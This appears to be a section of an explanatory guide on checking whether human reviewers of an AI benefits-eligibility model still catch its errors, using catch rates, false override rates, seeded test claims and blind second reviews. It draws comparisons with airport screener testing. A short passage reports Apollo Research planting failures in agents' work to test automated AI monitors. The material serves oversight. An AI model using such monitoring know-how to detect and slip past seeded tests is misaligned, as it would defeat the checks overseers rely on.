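The table shows the extra time, assuming each note takes a minute, one claim in five needs a ten-minute call, and 300 claimants have no other income. The two reviewers disagree about 29 of those 300 claims.

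| Change | Extra hours a month | Main support |
|---|---|---|
| Provisional decision before the score | 33 | Experiments in other settings |
| Calls about unclear claims | 67 | Comparisons between field studies |
| A reason for every final decision | 33 | Expert opinion |
| 400 audit claims mixed into the queue | 7 | Expert opinion |
| Second reviewer for 300 claims | 71 | Expert opinion |
| Two hours of training for each of ten reviewers | 20 | Experiments, according to EDPS |
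| Daily limit of 15 claims per reviewer | 0 in a normal month | Research on time pressure, but not on this limit |
| No penalty for overrides | 0 | Case studies |
| Warnings about missing data, no red scores | 0 | Expert opinion; experiments on explanations are mixed |
| **Total** | **231** | |

The audit claims add only seven hours because the office already pays for those audits, and the reviewer's provisional decision serves as the audit result. Practice without the tool adds no hours, since every claim now begins without a score. The daily limit requires much more staff time when referrals rise. With 3,000 referrals at about 16 minutes each, the office would need at least 267 more hours, mostly from borrowed staff.

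The total of 631 hours is 58% more than the office uses now, and the increase equals the work of about six more reviewers at the current 40 hours each. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how accurate the reviewers already are. If they wrongly refuse 55 of the 100 eligible claimants in the high band and the redesign reduces this to 25, preventing each wrongful refusal takes about eight extra hours. If they wrongly refuse only five and the redesign reduces this to two, preventing each one takes 77 extra hours.

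The office could start by applying the provisional decisions and the calls to a random half of the referrals, which would take about 50 hours a month. Auditors could then recheck a sample of decisions from both halves without knowing which half each claim was in.

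## How can an organisation tell whether its reviewers are still reviewing?

Even at a well-designed checkpoint, review can become a formality once the novelty wears off and the queue grows. The *override rate*, the share of cases in which reviewers depart from the model's output, is the easiest sign to watch because the software already records it, but it does not show whether reviewers overrode the right cases.

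Suppose two reviewers each handle 1,000 cases, 50 of which the model got wrong, and each overrides 30. Every case has only two possible answers, so overriding a wrong output corrects it and overriding a right one creates an error. One reviewer reads the files, while the other picks 30 cases at random, of which on average 5%, or 1.5, are model errors.

| | Reads the files | Overrides at random |
|---|---|---|
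| Overrides | 30 | 30 |
| Model errors corrected | 28 | 1.5 |
| Correct outputs changed | 2 | 28.5 |
| Wrong decisions at the end | 24 | 77 |

With no review at all, there would be 50 wrong decisions. Two other rates tell the reviewers apart:

Catch rate (h) = model errors that reviewers correct ÷ all model errors they review

False override rate (f) = correct outputs that reviewers change ÷ all correct outputs they review

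The careful reviewer has a catch rate of 56% and a false override rate of 0.2%. For the random one, both are 3%.

### When review reduces errors

Let e be the model's error rate in the cases under review. Without review, a share e of decisions is wrong. With review, the errors that reviewers miss remain, and their false overrides add new ones. Review therefore reduces the total when:

e × (1 − h) + f × (1 − e) < e

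which simplifies to:

h × e > f × (1 − e)

Suppose, for this calculation only, that the benefits office has people review all 10,000 claims, 500 of which have model errors.

| | Errors missed | Errors added | Wrong decisions | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 500 | 0 | 500 | 0% |
| h = 75%, f = 2% | 125 | 190 | 315 | 5.7% |
| h = 30%, f = 4% | 350 | 380 | 730 | 5.3% |

The second team leaves the office with worse decisions than the model would make alone, although it overrides the model at almost the same rate as the first team. Small changes in f matter a lot because the model produces 19 correct outputs for every wrong one.

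A good team can also become harmful when the model improves. If the model's error rate fell to 2%, the first team would miss 50 of the model's 200 errors and introduce 196 new ones, leaving 246 wrong decisions instead of the 200 there would be without review. The office should repeat the calculation after every change to the model.

The condition treats all errors as equally harmful, but in the high band they are not. The weaker team would save 30 of the band's 100 eligible claimants from a wrongful refusal and make 76 wrongful payments. Using the earlier checkpoint costs (50 for a wrongful refusal, 10 for a wrongful payment and 1 for a review), it would prevent 1,500 in harm, cause 760 and use 2,000 in staff time. The stronger team would prevent 3,750 in harm, cause 380 and use the same amount of staff time, so only the stronger team's reviews are worth their cost.

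A higher catch rate can also mean that reviewers have become more willing to override, without getting any better at finding errors. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, use a standard measure of the ability to tell right from wrong output:

d′ = z(h) − z(f)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve. The stronger team's d′ is 2.7, the weaker team's is 1.2, and anyone who overrides at random scores zero. In Gan and Gan's numerical illustration, people who catch 50% of errors with 5% false alarms would, with the same skill, catch 79% if they accepted 20% false alarms. Urging reviewers to override more could have the same effect.

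### Estimating the catch rate with seeded cases

Seeded test cases give the most direct estimate of h. Suppose the office places 60 eligible claims with wrongly high scores in the reviewers' queue, and they correctly pay 45. The catch rate is 75%, and its margin of error is:

1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25 ÷ 60) = 0.11

The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 64% to 86%. Halving that margin would take 240 seeded claims.

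The office also needs test cases with correct scores to measure f. In Gan and Gan's illustration, a test with 100 wrong and 100 correct outputs estimates d′ with a standard error of about 0.25. Raising the number of correct outputs to 400 reduces that to 0.16, because false alarms are rare and a small sample measures them poorly.

Airports already test baggage screeners this way on the job. *Threat image projection* inserts pictures of weapons or bombs into X-ray images of passengers' bags and records how many the screeners find. Real threats are so rare that screeners would otherwise get almost no practice or feedback. Under EU rules, screeners who fall below a minimum must retrain and pass a test before they screen again.

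*How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that screeners at one European airport found 88% of the projected threats. When 51 screeners rated 600 of the images, they judged about a third unrealistic. In some of these, the threat seemed to pass through another object, and in others it was somewhere no terrorist would hide it, such as a gun on top of a small purse. Such images are probably easier to spot, so the 88% likely overstates how many real threats the screeners would find. But screeners who do well on projected images also do well in a separate certification test, which supports using the results to compare people or periods.

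American airports had trouble keeping the tests running and secret. The Transportation Security Administration requires retraining when a screener misses a monthly target. Yet nearly 14% of airports reported no results from the projection tests in fiscal year 2013, according to *Aviation Security*, an audit by the US Government Accountability Office. At some airports, staff had to turn the tests off because of software problems on new X-ray machines.

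TSA also tests screeners by sending people through checkpoints with prohibited items. When a contractor repeated these tests at 40 airports in 2015, screeners did worse than in earlier tests by local staff. TSA officials suspected that the local tests had not stayed secret, and some airports struggled to find testers the screeners would not recognise. The gap later narrowed, but in 2019 GAO reported that TSA's security operations office still had problems with the quality of its test results.

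Laboratories have an easier task, because a test sample can look just like any other. The Houston Forensic Science Center, a crime laboratory, slipped 317 blood samples into its alcohol testing between 2015 and 2018. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in Blood Alcohol Analysis* reports that 89 contained no alcohol and that the laboratory found all 89 negative. With a sample of that size, the false positive rate could still be up to about 3%. Across its disciplines, the centre submitted 973 blind samples in that period, and analysts recognised 51 of them as tests.

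### Planted errors in AI output

Tests of people who check AI output are newer and less encouraging. In *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026), 12 people with teaching experience rated 12 teaching videos, then saw an AI judge's ratings and could revise their own. The researchers had changed some of the AI's ratings by at least two points on a five-point scale, which gave them 26 usable planted errors. The raters knew the AI could be wrong, but not that anyone had planted errors.

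They disagreed with the AI in 44% of their ratings of planted errors and in 10% of their ratings of correct output. If h and f had those values in a review of all 10,000 claims, reviewers would miss 280 errors and introduce 950 new ones, leaving 1,230 wrong decisions instead of 500. Review at those rates would help only if the model was wrong more than about 19% of the time.

Raters also often noticed a problem without acting on it. They revised 21% of their own ratings after seeing a planted error and 17% after seeing correct output. The benefits office should therefore score the final decision, not whether the reviewer expressed doubt. However, teaching quality is more subjective than benefit eligibility, and one researcher set the reference answers after seeing the AI's comments, so these percentages point to a risk but don't predict the rates in a benefits office.

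Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) report in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* that their organisation, Apollo Research, has planted failures in agents' work to test automated monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI. They found no AI company that had published a similar test for the people who review its own agents' work after the monitors, and they propose one. They cite airport screening and US clinical laboratories, which must process samples whose known results are withheld from them, or face sanctions.

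One proposal is to measure the share of planted flaws that remain uncaught after both automated monitoring and human review. At the benefits office, the result would be very different from that of a test of reviewers alone, because only 100 of the 500 model errors reach reviewers. If reviewers caught 75% of those, they would correct 75 of the 500 errors, an end-to-end catch rate of 15%.

### Realistic tests that harm nobody

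Errors that are easy to invent tend to be easy to find. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes a benchmark for AI programs that review scientific papers, made by planting 100 errors, ten in each paper. The first errors were so basic that the AI models found them quickly. Better ones required deleting text, such as the sentence that explained how the study calculated its main measure. Likewise, a missing page is a better test of the benefits office's reviewers than an absurd income.

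A similar benchmark, *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), uses a clean copy of each paper to measure false alarms and spreads 12 planted errors over three other copies, so that no copy contains an unusual number of errors. It grades the errors from subtle to blatant. The benefits office could do the same and report the catch rate for each grade. In the teaching experiment, raters caught 29% of the smallest planted errors and 55% of the largest, so an office could raise its average just by planting larger errors.

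Seeded cases test reviewers only on the kinds of error someone thought to plant. The office can base them on faults from past audits and appeals, such as the lost payroll records, and add new kinds regularly. It still won't learn how reviewers would handle a fault nobody has seen before.

The tests also change the work they measure. Adding 60 eligible claims to the high band raises the eligible share from 5% to nearly 8%, which gives reviewers more reason to look carefully. Airports run such tests partly for this effect. It is useful to the office too, but the catch rate might not stay at 75% if the tests stopped.

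Test claims must never affect a real person. The simplest way to ensure this is to use invented claims, or old ones with new names and details, instead of putting a false score on a live claim. A reviewer who trusted that false score could refuse someone who needs the money. For each test claim, the office needs several precautions:

- A hidden tag makes the software block any payment, letter or change to official records.
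- The bank account and postal address belong to the office, in case the tag fails.
- Someone answers the phone if the reviewer calls the claimant or employer.
- The software leaves the claim out of training data, baselines and workload statistics.

Whether the tests stay secret depends on who inserts them. In Houston, case managers stand between the analysts and the people who request lab work. *Solving Daubert's Dilemma for the Forensic Sciences Through Blind Testing* treats this arrangement as a precondition for blind testing. The benefits office could have its intake team insert the test claims without telling the reviewers or their managers which ones they are.

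Reviewers will still learn to recognise some of the test claims, perhaps because invented claimants never phone to ask about their money. The office can let reviewers mark claims they suspect are tests and check how often they are right. It can also occasionally have outsiders write the tests, as TSA did, and see whether the catch rate drops.

### Blind second reviews and appeals

In a blind second review, a second person decides a random sample of the reviewers' finished cases again, including cases where the reviewers agreed with the model. As in the office's random audits, the second person sees neither the score nor the first decision. Comparing their answers with the model's output and the first reviewer's decisions gives both h and f.

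This method estimates f more precisely than h. Reviewing a sample of 400 high-band claims would take 80 hours at 12 minutes each. About 380 of the outputs would be correct, and if the first reviewers had wrongly changed eight of those, f would be about 2%, with a 95% confidence interval from 1% to 4%. But the sample would include only about 20 model errors from which to estimate h. To find 60, the office would have to review 1,200 claims, which would take 240 hours. Reviewing 60 seeded claims would take 12 hours, plus perhaps an hour to write each one.

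Second reviewers also miss errors. Suppose first reviewers correct 75 of 100 model errors, and second reviewers recognise those 75 and find ten more. The office would count 85 errors and calculate a catch rate of 88%, when the true rate is 75%. It can reduce this bias by giving second reviewers more time and evidence than the first reviewers had.

*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) describes how American states audit food benefits. Each month, a state draws a random sample of households, and its auditors re-examine the files, interview the recipients again and gather new information. These audits measure errors in the final payments, so a state would also have to keep the system's original output to find out what its reviewers had corrected.

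Without such measurements, planners have to guess how often reviewers correct errors. Chohlas-Wood simulated a check before payment and assumed that reviewers would correct errors 50% of the time when they searched part of a file, and 80% of the time when AI pointed to a specific error. Under the main assumptions, using risk scores alone to target reviews cost about seven times as much as combining them with AI flags. The combination kept its advantage under many other assumptions, but a state that adopted the system would still need to measure whether its own reviewers corrected close to 80% of the errors AI pointed to.

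Successful appeals can give an upper limit on the catch rate. In the earlier example, the 38 claimants who won their appeals were all eligible people whom the model had placed in the high band and a reviewer had refused. If the band contained 100 eligible people, reviewers caught at most 62 of them. The real figure is probably lower, since many wrongly refused people do not appeal. Some successful appeals may rest on evidence that no reviewer could have obtained, so the office should read the rulings as well as count them. The office can learn little about f from appeals, because hardly anyone appeals against a wrongful payment.

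### Time, clicks and agreement

Software can record signs of careless review every day at almost no cost. These signs can help an organisation notice a problem between tests, but they don't measure whether decisions are right.

**Time per case** is most useful at the extremes. Nobody can read a benefits file in five seconds, but a file that stays open for 12 minutes may mean that the reviewer was away from the desk. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* suggests looking for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, or that take no longer when the work is more complex. But reviewers get faster with experience, so a shorter time may be harmless.

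**The share of files opened** can show that a review did not happen. If the proof of eligibility is in the payslips and the reviewer never opened them, the reviewer decided without that proof. Opening a file does not show that the reviewer read it, since it takes only one click.

**Agreement by score band** can expose random overrides. Suppose 10% of claims at the lower end of the high band are eligible, compared with 2% at the upper end. Reviewers who find most of the errors should override more often at the lower end. Someone who overrides 5% at both ends may be picking claims at random. But a reviewer could produce the expected pattern by looking only at the scores. The breakdown can also reveal rubber-stamped rejections like those the ICO found in recruitment.

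The office can use seeded cases to check these signals. If reviewers who spend four minutes on a claim catch as many planted errors as those who spend 12, time is a poor warning sign for that team, and the office should stop recording it.

### Gaming and fairness

Any of these measures can lose its value when it becomes a target, a problem known as *Goodhart's law*. Reviewers can meet a required override rate of 5% with random overrides, and if managers reward the catch rate alone, reviewers can override everything. Tracking h and f together makes this harder, because approving too readily lowers h and overriding too readily raises f.

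Managers also have reasons to manipulate the numbers. From October 2027, American states with a payment error rate of 6% or more must pay part of the cost of food benefits, which could be over a billion dollars a year for some states. Each state's own auditors review the sample used to calculate that rate, so they may be pressured to find fewer errors. A benefits office could reduce that pressure by having someone outside the review team choose the test cases and score the results.

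Monitoring reviewers is also workplace surveillance. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* acknowledges this and warns that an employer could reuse the data to judge staff performance. The objection applies most strongly to constant logging of clicks and minutes, which shows a lot about a person's working day but little about their accuracy. Seeded cases are less intrusive, but they involve deception. The office should tell reviewers that it uses seeded cases, why it does so, and who sees the results, without revealing which claims are seeded.

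Monthly results are too noisy for judging individual reviewers. If ten reviewers share 60 seeded claims, each gets six. Even if all ten have a true catch rate of 75%, each has about a 17% chance of catching three or fewer, so in a typical month one or two will look poor by chance. After a year, each reviewer has had 72 seeded claims, and the margin of error on their catch rate is still about ten percentage points. The office should therefore report monthly results for the team and compare individuals only over longer periods.

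Testing can also hurt the performance it is supposed to measure. TSA screeners complained that parts of their annual exam caused unnecessary anxiety. In 2015 the agency spread the exam over the year and let screeners practise before the scored attempt, and pass rates rose. The rise may be due to less anxiety or to an easier exam.

Tests can also benefit reviewers. If nine out of ten miss the same planted error, the problem is probably the file, the screen or the test itself, so it would be unfair to blame an individual for a similar mistake. The TSA re-examines images that screeners often miss, in case they are unrealistically difficult. Reviewers should be able to see the test cases they missed and dispute the official answer.

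The ICO's *Human review*, part of the regulator's guidance on auditing AI, expects organisations to log overrides with the reasons, give reviewers a manageable caseload, and have a way to re-examine or overturn decisions, for example if one reviewer has gone badly wrong. One optional measure is "mystery shopping", in which the organisation gives reviewers deliberately misleading information to check that their input is meaningful.

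### When the catch rate falls

The benefits office can add six rows to its dashboard:

| Measurement | Usual | Investigate when | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catch rate in the high band | 75% | Reviewers catch fewer than 39 of 60 | Seeded claims, monthly |
| False override rate | 2% | It passes 4% over three months | Blind second review |
| End-to-end catch rate | 15% | It falls for three months in a row | Seeded claims in all bands |
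| Override rate by score | Higher for lower scores | It is the same at every score | Software log |
| Median time per claim | 12 minutes | It drops below 8 | Software log |
| Seeded claims that reviewers recognise | 5% | It passes 15% | Reviewers' marks |

The first limit balances false alarms against missed problems. If the true catch rate stays at 75%, the result will fall below 39 by chance in about 3% of months, or roughly once every three years. If the rate falls to 60%, the alarm has about a 75% chance of sounding in the first month. A drop to 60% would mean 15 more wrongful refusals a month, so an occasional false alarm is acceptable.

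When the alarm sounds, the manager of the decision system follows a fixed order:

1. **Check the test.** The manager confirms that the planted errors were no harder than usual and that the software showed reviewers the right files.
2. **Protect claimants.** Until the cause is clear, a second reviewer decides every proposed refusal that would leave someone without income. Other refusals wait if there are too few staff.
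3. **Find the pattern.** If reviewers missed one kind of error, they may need training or a better file. If everyone missed more of every kind, the caseload is a likelier cause. If the misses come from one person, that person gets a private conversation and perhaps a break, a change of task or retraining.
4. **Recheck past decisions.** Staff reopen refusals made since the last good result, starting with claims that resemble the ones reviewers missed.
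5. **Test again.** The extra protection ends after two normal months in a row, with planted errors that the retraining did not cover.

If the catch rate stays low, the director has to change the checkpoint or stop using the model for refusals.
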